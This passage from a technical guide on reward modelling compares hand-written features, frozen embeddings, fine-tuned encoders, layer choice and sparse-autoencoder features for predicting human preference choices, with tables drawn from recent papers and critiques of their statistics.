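| Liking, representational | 0.335 | 0.429 |

A short feature list therefore doesn't always predict better than an embedding when data are scarce. Part of the gap may come from the prediction models, though, because the hand-crafted features went into a linear regression and the embedding into a multilayer neural network. Oddly, the embedding helped a lot in predicting the beauty of abstract paintings but hardly at all in predicting liking, even though the paintings were the same.

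### Adding features to a text model

A builder can also combine hand-written features with an embedding. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four such features to reward models for chatbot answers: the answer's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The head also had terms that let a feature's effect depend on the text. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs.

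The best of ten models was a reward model based on DeBERTa, a pretrained language encoder. It was also the strongest of the ten when given text alone, with a ROC-AUC of 0.74. Adding hand-written features raised this to 0.84, which Oprea and Bâra report as a 14% (relative) gain.

| Input to the DeBERTa model | ROC-AUC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
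| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

These gains are surprisingly large, since all four features can be computed from text that DeBERTa already reads and hardly differ between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, yet adding length alone raised accuracy by 3 points. The refusal indicator was positive for 72% to 73% of answers in both groups, which is so high that the indicator probably detects more than refusals.

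Oprea and Bâra's explanation is that features which look weak individually can be informative in combination. But adding all four raised the ROC-AUC by 0.10, less than the 0.16 total of their separate gains. If the features mainly helped each other, the combined gain should exceed that total. They could still interact with the text. With thousands of test pairs, an 11-point rise in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference in training or a leaked label could produce one. A useful control would be to give every pair the feature values of some other pair and retrain the model. Any remaining gain would have to come from something other than the features.

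### Asking people which features matter

If the features have names, the builder can ask people which ones decided their choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, using pairs of mushrooms described by six features, such as colour, shape and smell. In the fullest version, people chose a mushroom, said which of the two they preferred on each feature, and described in words which features mattered. The method assumes that any feature they did not mention in that description was irrelevant to the choice.

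Suppose A has features (0, 1) and B has (10, 2), and a person chooses A and mentions only the first feature. The method swaps the values of the second feature and adds an artificial comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). The two difference vectors are (−10, −1) and (−10, 1). Their second entries push the second feature's weight in opposite directions and roughly cancel, so that weight stays close to zero. With six features and only one mentioned, a single choice can produce up to 31 extra comparisons. People may mention only their main reason, in which case some of the artificial comparisons will be wrong.

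With simulated annotators, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons needed, especially when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues show this reduction in learning curves but don't summarize it as a single number. The curves count pairs, but each pair in the full method requires seven judgments and a description, so the method saves less of people's time than the reduction in pairs suggests.

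The researchers then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each of three types of query, and got similar results. Each participant answered 30 queries using assigned rules for calculating a mushroom's tastiness, not their own preferences. The study shows that people can report features they have just read about, which may be easier than knowing what drives their own tastes.

Participants who answered the fullest queries did not take significantly longer than those who made ordinary comparisons, but participants who skipped the description did, even though they had less to do than the group with the fullest queries. With only 12 people per group, both results may reflect who happened to be in each group.

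Feature queries can also teach a model when a feature matters. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), each query shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also call them equal. A small network learns from the answers to adjust the feature, producing a "calibrated feature" that ideally has the same value at every distance when the stove is off. A linear head then learns each calibrated feature's weight from ordinary comparisons.

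The baselines were networks that learned a shared representation from comparisons made under one or more other reward functions. The table shows accuracy with simulated users in three robot tasks where every feature's importance depended on the situation.

| Object the robot carries | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best baseline, 5 | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best baseline, 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
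| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

When only one feature depended on the situation, the lead after five comparisons was as large as 14.9 points. Real users might benefit less, because the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is exactly the structure the method assumes.

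Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method reaches the same accuracy as the baselines with a tenth as many preference queries. This excludes the pre-training queries, of which there were 100 for one calibrated feature and 300 for three. The baselines got the same number of pre-training queries, so the comparison is fair, but the total saving for a single reward function is much smaller. For example, if the method needed 10 queries after pre-training and a baseline needed 100, adding 100 pre-training queries to each would give totals of 110 and 200. The total saving approaches tenfold only if the same calibrated features are reused for many reward functions.

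The researchers also tested the feature queries on 12 real people, who taught the robot their own preferences about two features. Each person answered 100 queries per feature (8 to 10 minutes, according to the instructions) and then rated how well each version of the feature matched what they wanted. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average rating was 12.3 for the original feature, 19.4 after 25 queries, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. The researchers did not measure how well the features predicted these people's choices, so the evidence for the tenfold saving comes only from simulated users. When asked how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, six participants described the same general preference and the other six described five variations on it. Features calibrated to one person may therefore need more queries before they suit another.

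## Using a pretrained model: frozen embeddings, fine-tuning and the layer to read

A pretrained encoder removes the need to write a list of features, but the builder still has to decide whether to train the encoder on the comparisons, which of its layers to read, and what to give it as input.

### Fitting a head on stored embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector, called a hidden state. With a frozen encoder, the builder takes these steps:

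1. Join the prompt and each answer into one text, in the format the encoder saw during its own training.
2. Run the encoder once on each text and take the hidden states from one layer.
3. Turn the tokens' vectors into a single embedding, either by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's.
4. Save the embeddings, subtract the rejected answer's from the chosen one's, and fit a head to the differences.

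Ten thousand comparisons contain up to 20,000 different answers. At 2,048 four-byte numbers per answer, the embeddings from one layer take up to 164 megabytes. Saving every layer of a 28-layer encoder takes up to 4.6 gigabytes, which is small enough that the builder can run the encoder once and choose the layer afterwards.

The head can only reweight and combine what the embedding already contains. If the encoder gives almost the same embedding to an answer with a correct date and one with a wrong date, a linear head needs very large weights to separate them, and the penalty discourages large weights.

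### Training the whole network

Fine-tuning removes that restriction. The standard design, which Lambert sets out with code, adds a linear layer to a language model to turn the top layer's hidden state for the last token into a single number. The last token is a natural choice in a model that processes text from left to right, because only its hidden state can reflect the whole answer. The network scores the prompt with the chosen answer and then with the rejected answer, and the loss is again −log σ of the chosen score minus the rejected score.

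The score for answer A is r(A) = w·h(A), where h(A) is the encoder's hidden state and w holds the head's weights. When people choose answer A over answer B, the update moves w in the direction of h(A) − h(B), as it does with a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, so that h(A) shifts in the direction of w and h(B) shifts the opposite way. If people's choices depend on whether dates are correct, the encoder can learn to represent correct and wrong dates more differently. It can also memorise quirks of individual training answers, and Lambert notes that most developers train for only one pass through the data to avoid this.

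The encoder's updates depend on the head's weights w, so a head that starts with random weights at first pushes the encoder in arbitrary directions. Fitting the head on frozen embeddings before unfreezing the encoder helps prevent this and takes little compute.

Some designs train only part of the network. LoRA, for example, trains a small set of added weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) unfroze only the last two layers of a small reward model, about 6 million parameters or 16% of the total. Its larger experiment used 3,500 training comparisons from a simulated annotator. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders with LoRA on 95,017 comparisons, then froze them and fitted a linear head for each of five qualities. The detailed labels covered only 18,800 answers, but the heads could use encoders already adapted on the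 larger set of comparisons.

### What the two designs cost

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B with LoRA on 10,000 samples, which took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. That was 170 times as long as training a small network on the model's frozen embeddings, which took 28 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning even the much older GPT-2 took 879 seconds on the GPU and more than two hours on a CPU.

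The 28 seconds exclude the time to compute the embeddings. Encoding an answer takes one forward pass through the network. Fine-tuning the network on it also takes a backward pass, so it takes roughly two or three times as much computation in total. Freezing therefore saves far less than the factor of 170 if the builder fits only one head, once. The saving becomes large with the second head, which can reuse the stored embeddings.

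A careful comparison requires training many heads. For example, testing every combination of four training sizes, five seeds and ten penalty strengths takes 200 runs. If each run used 10,000 samples, all 200 would take about 1.6 hours with stored embeddings and 11 days with LoRA on one GPU.

Stored embeddings also save computation during testing. Picking the best of 500 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, for three language models and two tasks, means scoring 6 million answers. Sun and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 100 GPU hours with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and it has to be repeated for every new reward model. With stored embeddings, scoring a million answers takes about a minute. This speed let them train and test 12,000 heads in about 22 hours on one 128-core machine, to check earlier findings that averaging several reward models gives better picks. Averaging did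 help, though less when only about 5% of the labels were wrong.

If the language model that generates the answers also serves as the encoder, the embeddings require no extra computation, because the model already computed the hidden states while generating them.

### Where frozen embeddings win and where fine-tuning wins

*Reusing Embeddings* makes a useful comparison because it uses the same pretrained network, Gemma 2B, on both sides. The prompts came from Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF), with 40,000 prompts each for helpfulness and harmlessness, and three language models wrote ten answers to each prompt. The training sets had 500 to 10,000 simulated labels, of which about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% were wrong.

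Heads trained on frozen embeddings matched or beat fine-tuned Gemma when labels were few or very noisy. Fine-tuned Gemma did better only on helpfulness, with more and cleaner labels. These heads also varied less from run to run than fine-tuned Gemma, and they beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition.

Noisy labels favour the same design as scarce labels because each noisy label provides less information. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else, then a noisy label on a closely matched pair provides about (1 − 2e)² times the Fisher information of an error-free one.

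| Error rate | Worth of one label | Worth of 10,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.81 | 8,100 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 400 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

By this estimate, 10,000 labels with a 40% error rate are about as useful as 500 labels with a 5% error rate. Sun and colleagues' simulated errors were more common on close pairs, so the estimate fits their experiment only roughly, but it shows that the noisiest training sets were effectively very small. A network with two billion parameters can learn little from the equivalent of 100 clean labels.

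The difference between harmlessness and helpfulness may come from what the encoder already represents. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze various language models and reward models and fitted linear classifiers to their top-layer vectors. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no reward-model training, the classifier distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones 80.4% of the time, but helpful from unhelpful ones only 66.3% of the time. With two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on harmlessness was 86.5% and 90.9%. Fine-tuning therefore made harm easier to detect from the vector, but much of the information was already there.

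In another column of that study's results, five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% at telling basic answers from expert ones, probably because their classifiers always predicted the more common label. Gains on qualities like this one don't necessarily mean that fine-tuning added information.

*Reusing Embeddings* does not rule out better results from fine-tuning. LoRA changes an encoder less than full fine-tuning does, and Sun and colleagues note that fine-tuned models are sensitive to many settings, so a longer search over those settings might have helped. They also acknowledge that training the whole network has worked best in most areas of machine learning, and that the argument for stopping at frozen embeddings gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

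### A linear model against GPT-2 on human choices

The labels in those experiments were simulated. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) includes a test on real human choices in its appendix. The paper's method produces artificial comparisons that don't reveal private data. It relies on a linear reward model over embeddings, and the test was meant to check whether a linear model was good enough. On Anthropic-HH, the linear model predicted 66% of choices correctly, and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted 62%.

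This is little evidence about freezing versus fine-tuning in general, because GPT-2 is a weak baseline. OpenAI released it in 2019, whereas Gao and Yang's default encoder, bge-large-en-v1.5, dates from 2023, and its developers trained it specifically to produce useful embeddings. The comparison changes both the encoder and the training method, so the better encoder could account for the whole difference. Fine-tuning bge-large-en-v1.5 itself would have been a fairer test. The result also matches Sun and colleagues' earlier finding that frozen embeddings from a newer model beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 under all conditions.

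The 4-point lead is not very certain either. Gao and Yang drew 1,000 test comparisons from the dataset for their evaluations. If exactly one of the two models was right on 40% of them, the standard error of the difference would be 2 points, and the lead would be just at the edge of statistical significance.

Other reward models have done better than GPT-2 on the same dataset. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports 70.2% accuracy for a reward model trained on the full training set and 62.4%, about the same as GPT-2, for one trained on a tenth of it with the same settings.

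Frozen embeddings can also score below 66%. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The table lists these results.

| Reward model | Encoder | Training data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head, Kirin | frozen | 32,000 pairs | 61.5% |
| Small neural network, Kirin | frozen | 32,000 pairs | 64.9% |
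| Linear head, Gao and Yang | frozen | Anthropic-HH | 66% |
| GPT-2, Gao and Yang | fine-tuned | Anthropic-HH | 62% |
| *Alignment-Aware Decoding* | fine-tuned | a tenth of the training set | 62.4% |
| *Alignment-Aware Decoding* | fine-tuned | full training set | 70.2% |

For comparison, always picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time on Kirin's test pairs. The test sets differ, so gaps of a point or two aren't meaningful, and no encoder appears in both a frozen row and a fine-tuned row. Still, the fine-tuned model with the full training set is ahead by at least 4 points. It gained 7.8 points from ten times the data, which suggests that fine-tuning keeps improving with training sets larger than those in *Reusing Embeddings*. Movva and colleagues compared dense embeddings with fine-tuned models on seven datasets of human choices, and the next section covers their results.

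Kirin's neural network also shows that the head can cause some of the shortfall of a frozen design. On the top 512 principal components of the embeddings, a linear head reached 62.5%, and the neural network did 2.3 points better on the same pairs with the same encoder. (The linear head did slightly better on these 512 components than on the full 2,048-number embeddings.) If a linear head isn't accurate enough, a small network is worth trying before fine-tuning.

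### Which layer to read

The standard fine-tuned reward model computes its score from the top layer, and the choice of layer may not matter much because training can adapt it. The choice can matter a lot with a frozen encoder, because a language model's top layers prepare the prediction of the next token and may retain less information about the quality of the whole answer.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read both images and text. Each reward model was one linear head on a frozen encoder, and its input was the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens. The head for the smallest encoder had 2,048 weights. To find the best layer, they saved the hidden states of every layer, trained a quick head on each with 8,000 pairs and five seeds, and compared the heads on Multimodal RewardBench,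 a collection of labelled answer pairs about images.

| Encoder | Number of layers | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 28 | 4 below the top |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36 | 6 below the top |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36 | 12 below the top |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64 | 12 below the top |
| GLM-4.1V-9B (another family) | 40 | 12 below the top |

The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers but peak at different depths, so the number of layers doesn't determine which one is best to read. A rule such as "read the layer two thirds of the way up" would work for the 8B model but not for the others. The peaks are several layers wide, though, so the choice doesn't have to be exact.

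Li and colleagues then trained full heads on the last layer and on the chosen layer of the 4B model. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy was 57.5% with the last layer and 63.3% with the chosen layer. These categories exclude visual question answering and a safety category in which the scores mostly reflected the length of the answer. Li and colleagues had chosen the layer on this same benchmark, so the results on VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose it, are more convincing.

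| Encoder and benchmark | Last layer | Chosen layer | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 57.5% | 63.3% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, VL-RewardBench | 65.9% | 68.0% | 2.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, Multimodal RewardBench, all categories | 62.8% | 69.2% | 6.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, VL-RewardBench | 59.8% | 60.2% | 0.4 |

The gains on the second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, are much smaller. Its 1,247 pairs are too few to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero, and even 2.1 points could be chance. The 4B model gained most on pairs that test for hallucination (claims that the image doesn't support), where its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. Picking the luckiest of 36 layers probably can't explain a gain of 5.8 points by itself, given how smooth the peaks are. More likely, the best layer depends on what the test pairs are about, so a builder should choose it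 using validation comparisons similar to those the reward model will score.

Quick sweeps can also be misleading. At three of the four model sizes in Li and colleagues' sweep, taking the last token's vector looked better than averaging the vectors, but it was 7.5 points worse in the only full training run that tested it. A sweep can still narrow the choice to a few layers, which the builder can then compare using the full training procedure.

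A reward model can also read several layers together, but it then has more weights to learn. Kirin tried something similar with the four passes that Ouro makes through its layers. The last pass alone gave 61.5% accuracy, and all four together, with 8,192 numbers per answer, gave 60.6%. The difference could be chance, but the extra numbers clearly didn't help a linear head trained on 32,000 comparisons.

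### What unfreezing changed, and what edited captions can teach

Li and colleagues generated their training pairs with a program instead of asking people to choose between options. Each pair consisted of a real image caption, labelled as the chosen option, and usually an altered copy. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Some copies had sentences out of order or the end of another image's caption, and a few pairs used a different image's caption instead of a copy. The program could make 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

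For comparison, the researchers trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset in which AI feedback determined the preferred answer. They did this with the 2B encoder frozen and again with its language layers unfrozen.

| Training pairs | Encoder | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | Its five categories | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
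| RLAIF-V | frozen | 55.1% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | fine-tuned | 63.7% | 68.6% | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Captions with one word changed | frozen | 82.0% | 67.3% | 57.4% | 74.7% |

Unfreezing the encoder raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the held-out curated pairs and by 10.9 points on Multimodal RewardBench. The last column excludes 326 test pairs that also appear in RLAIF-V. The fine-tuned models scored about 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that weren't trained on them, so including them would have overstated the benefit of fine-tuning.

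The frozen head was barely more accurate than guessing on the curated pairs, yet the same encoder did well with edited captions. This is probably because an edited caption differs from the original in very little apart from the error, so a linear head can easily find the relevant direction. Two complete answers to a question about an image differ in many ways. Fine-tuning lets the network emphasize the differences that matter, which a linear head on fixed vectors can't do. The size of the gain from fine-tuning is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run, and because the frozen head read a layer that Li and colleagues had selected using edited captions.

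The benchmarks have human labels, so the results show that frozen hidden states contain information that predicts people's judgments, and that a linear head can find some of it without seeing a human choice. But the head learned to detect factual damage to a caption, which is only one of the things people care about. On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, the five encoders' heads were right 68% to 81% of the time. On its 181 general pairs they were right only 35% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although a head trained only on single-word changes reached 63%. The best layer for detecting a wrong colour may also be a poor one for judging tone or politeness, and the study doesn't measure which layer would be best for learning from human comparisons or how many comparisons a head would need.

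One of the failed variants shows a risk of building comparisons automatically. Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer captions written by people over captions written by a model, and it got only 36% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench right. It had evidently learned to recognise human writing, which was the most consistent difference in its training pairs but didn't help it compare two answers written by models. The later section on what held-out accuracy leaves out covers their results on picking the best of a model's own answers, where benchmark accuracy was a poor guide.

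### What the input must contain

Reading a different layer or training more cannot recover information that the encoder never received. The input should generally include everything that could affect the person's choice, such as the prompt, the earlier conversation and any image or document the answer refers to.

Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this on photo cropping in *CropReward*. They took 1,019 photographs and cropped each one with 14 different methods. With the uncropped original, that made 15 options and 105 possible pairs per photograph, or 106,995 pairs in total. Twenty graduate students who specialise in image aesthetics supplied the labels, and could call two options equivalent. The researchers fitted a score to each option with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, then trained a reward model to reproduce the differences between these scores. They trained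 the model on 819 photographs and tested it on the other 200.

The reward model is Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA and a two-layer head, and it takes the original photograph and one crop together as input. In the ablation, Sheng and colleagues trained the same model to judge each crop without the original, and all ten measures fell.

| Measure | General photos: with original | Without | Portraits: with original | Without |
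| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with people's scores | 0.833 | 0.715 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Rank correlation with people's scores | 0.763 | 0.607 | 0.787 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy on pairs, including ties | 76.1% | 70.6% | 77.7% | 71.0% |
| Top-scoring option is people's favourite | 30% | 18% | 32% | 13% |
| Top-scoring option is in people's top three | 60% | 45% | 59% | 45% |

A crop may look well composed even though it has cut off a second person or the view that made the photograph interesting. The annotators could see such losses, but the model couldn't detect them without the original. Each column covers only 100 photographs, so the last two rows are imprecise, but the ranking measures use all 15 options per photograph and show the same pattern. Removing the original lowered performance about as much as a huge reduction in model size. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's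 rank correlations (0.607 and 0.624) were close to those of a 3-million-parameter crop scorer that Sheng and colleagues trained on the same data (0.628 and 0.617).

The uncropped photograph also helps to fix the absolute level of the scores, which comparisons alone don't determine. Because it is an option in every set, Sheng and colleagues could set its score to zero. A positive score then means that people prefer the crop to the original. Builders of other reward models could do the same if every set of options includes a natural default, such as the current version of a text being edited.

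The encoder has to read the original and the crop together, because a separately embedded original would cancel out of the comparison under a linear head, just as a separate prompt vector does.

An encoder's length limit can remove part of a long text unnoticed. The two conversations in an Anthropic-HH pair are identical until the final reply. An earlier version of Kirin's experiment cut off the end of long conversations, which removed the only part that differed. As a result, 7.7% of the held-out pairs became identical, and accuracy was 4 to 5 points too low. Cutting the beginning instead fixed the problem, but the model may then miss what the user originally asked. Counting the pairs that become identical after shortening takes a minute and catches the error.

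The format of the text also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues trained their heads on texts that put the prompt in the user's part of the conversation and the answer in the assistant's part. When they put both in the user's part at test time, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on one benchmark's reasoning tasks, and by 5 to 9 points on those with text-only answers. Stored embeddings should therefore come with a record of the exact format, the layer and the method of combining tokens, because a head trained on embeddings made with one set of these settings may fail on embeddings made with another.

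### Choosing a design

The number of labels and their noise can be combined into a single figure. If two people who judge the same pair agree a share A of the time, and all pairs are about equally lopsided, the factor (1 − 2e)² from the table of error rates equals 2A − 1. So n labels are worth roughly n(2A − 1) error-free ones. With 68% agreement, 10,000 labels are worth about 3,600 error-free ones. With 58% agreement, roughly the level among the graphic designers in *TASTE*, they are worth about 1,600.

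The computing budget mostly limits which encoders the builder can train. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 32 gigabytes for a 2-billion-parameter model and 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter one. The texts take additional memory. LoRA needs about 2 bytes per parameter for the frozen weights, plus a little for the added ones. A frozen encoder only runs forwards, so the builder can rent a GPU for that step and do everything else on a CPU.

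With these figures, the builder can proceed as follows.

1. Fit a linear head to frozen embeddings whatever the budget. Try several layers from the middle to the top, choose the penalty on validation comparisons, and check that the input includes what the annotators saw.
2. Plot the learning curve. If it is still rising at the largest training size, more labels will help, and buying them may be a better use of money than a GPU.
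3. If the curve has levelled off well below the noise ceiling, try a small neural network as the head, then a newer or larger encoder. Both are still cheap.
4. Decide whether to fine-tune using the table below.
5. Compare the fine-tuned model with the best frozen one on the same test pairs, and keep it only if the gain is large enough to matter for the intended use.

| Worth in error-free labels | CPU, with a GPU only for encoding | One GPU for several hours | Several GPUs |
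| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 | Linear head, perhaps on 20 to 100 principal components | The same, also trying an encoder that someone has fine-tuned on similar comparisons | The same, with a larger frozen encoder |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Linear head or small network | Also try LoRA, with several seeds | Also try LoRA on a larger model |
| Over 10,000 | Small network on the best available embeddings | LoRA, with the frozen model as a baseline | LoRA or full fine-tuning, with the frozen model as a baseline |

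The boundaries at 1,000 and 10,000 labels are rough. In *Reusing Embeddings*, fine-tuning overtook frozen embeddings on helpfulness between 500 and 10,000 labels, but had no clear advantage on harmlessness by 10,000. Fine-tuning probably overtakes with fewer labels when the preference depends on details the encoder barely represents, and with more when the relevant information is already easy to read from the embeddings. Testing both methods on a few thousand labels will locate the boundary better than any general rule.

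## Using sparse features that can be named

A reward model trained on embeddings can predict people's choices without showing its builder the reasons for them. Hand-written features have names, but someone has to think of them first. A sparse autoencoder lets the builder find features in the embedding and name them afterwards, though the resulting reward model is usually less accurate.

### Turning an embedding into a few active features

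A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of directions in the embedding space. It measures how strongly an embedding x points along each direction, keeps the K largest of these activations and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the embedding from what remains:

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

Here z is the list of activations, the columns of D are the directions and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts W, D and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, without using people's choices.

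In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The embedding (1.7, 1.2) has activations of 1.7, 1.2, 2.08 and 0.06. If K is 1, only the third feature stays active, and the network rebuilds the embedding as (1.66, 1.25). One active feature replaces two numbers with little error because the dictionary includes a direction close to that of this embedding.

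Movva and colleagues start from embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Their networks describe the difference between two answers with about four active features out of 32. The networks allow negative activations, so one feature can record, for example, that answer A has more formatting (positive), that answer B has more (negative) or that the two don't differ (zero). Networks limited to positive activations tended to learn two features for the same difference, one for each answer. A second term in the loss measures how well the first eight features alone rebuild the embedding, which encourages a mix of broad and specific features.

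Larger dictionaries contained more distinct features but also more duplicates, and they did not predict choices any better. On one dataset, a dictionary of 128 features had 72 distinct ones, while a dictionary of 32 had 24.

### Naming the features and checking the names

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues take five pairs from the top 5% of its activations and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the two answers. They do this five times with different pairs, which gives five candidate names. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer, if either, fits each name better. A name's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's activations. The researchers keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

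They put two simpler sets of 32 features through the same process. The table shows averages over seven datasets.

| Source of the 32 features | Average fidelity | Features with a significant name | Of these, distinct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding numbers that vary most | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Top principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The sparse features are clearly easier to name, but a fidelity of 0.33 is not high. A name with that correlation explains about 11% of the variance in the feature's activations. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough to pass the significance test. The correlations are limited partly because the judgments have only three possible values. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of activations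 before relying on it.

In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose among four answers written to reflect different values, some annotators explained their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the most predictive features. By their median ratings, all 47 names were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding the data.

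### What 32 features can predict

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their main chart reports the AUC (0.5 is chance) on five of the datasets for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and for logistic regressions on the dense embeddings and on the sparse features. The last column of the table divides the sparse features' gain over chance by the fine-tuned model's gain.

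| Dataset | Fine-tuned model | Embeddings of answers | Embeddings of prompt and answers | 32 sparse features | Share of fine-tuned gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM (contested topics) | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.671 | 77% |
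| Reddit (upvoted comments) | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.672 | 67% |

The paper's headline figure of 67% is the average of the five percentages in the last column. Dividing one average gain by the other gives 0.172/0.266, or 65%. The results differ because averaging the percentages gives every dataset equal weight, even though the fine-tuned model's gain over chance ranges from 0.216 to 0.333. The paper's other headline figure, that the sparse features achieve 84% of the dense embeddings' gain, is also an average of percentages.

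The results behind both averages vary widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the named features predict almost as well as the fine-tuned model. On HH-RLHF, they miss most of what is predictable, so a list of their effects would poorly summarize what those annotators wanted.

About two thirds of the average gap between the sparse features and the fine-tuned model already exists with the dense embeddings (0.766 against 0.703). The remaining third comes from reducing 1,536 numbers to 32 features. A better embedding might therefore improve the predictions more than a better autoencoder would.

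Including the prompt in the embedded text made almost no difference on average. Movva and colleagues suggest this is because answers often reveal what the user asked for, as when an answer begins by mentioning a trip to Rome on a budget. When they added terms for the interaction between prompt and answer, the average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, but on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

The short feature list should help most when labels are scarce. Fitting 32 weights to 500 comparisons adds about 0.03 nats to the log loss by the earlier d/(2n) estimate, while fitting 1,536 unpenalised weights to the same data would have no finite solution. Training the autoencoder requires pairs of answers but no labels. Movva and colleagues don't report learning curves, so it is unclear whether the sparse features would beat a well-penalised linear head on the dense embeddings with a few hundred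 labels.

### From a named preference to relabelled data

To measure a feature's effect, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression with that feature and the difference in word count:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's activation and ℓ is A's word count minus B's. Without ℓ, many features would get credit for correlating with longer answers. They then convert β into the change in predicted win rate when the feature favours A instead of B. The full lists for the seven datasets contain 160 named features, somewhat more than the average in the earlier table implies, and 98 of these significantly predict choices.

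In the Arena data, Markdown formatting raised an answer's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect. In most of the pairs with the highest activations, one answer rightly refused a toxic request and the other complied. Arena users nearly always chose the one that complied. In HH-RLHF, however, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points, so a reward model trained on both datasets is trained on conflicting choices.

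Movva and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the edited data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other categories stayed within the original model's margin of error.

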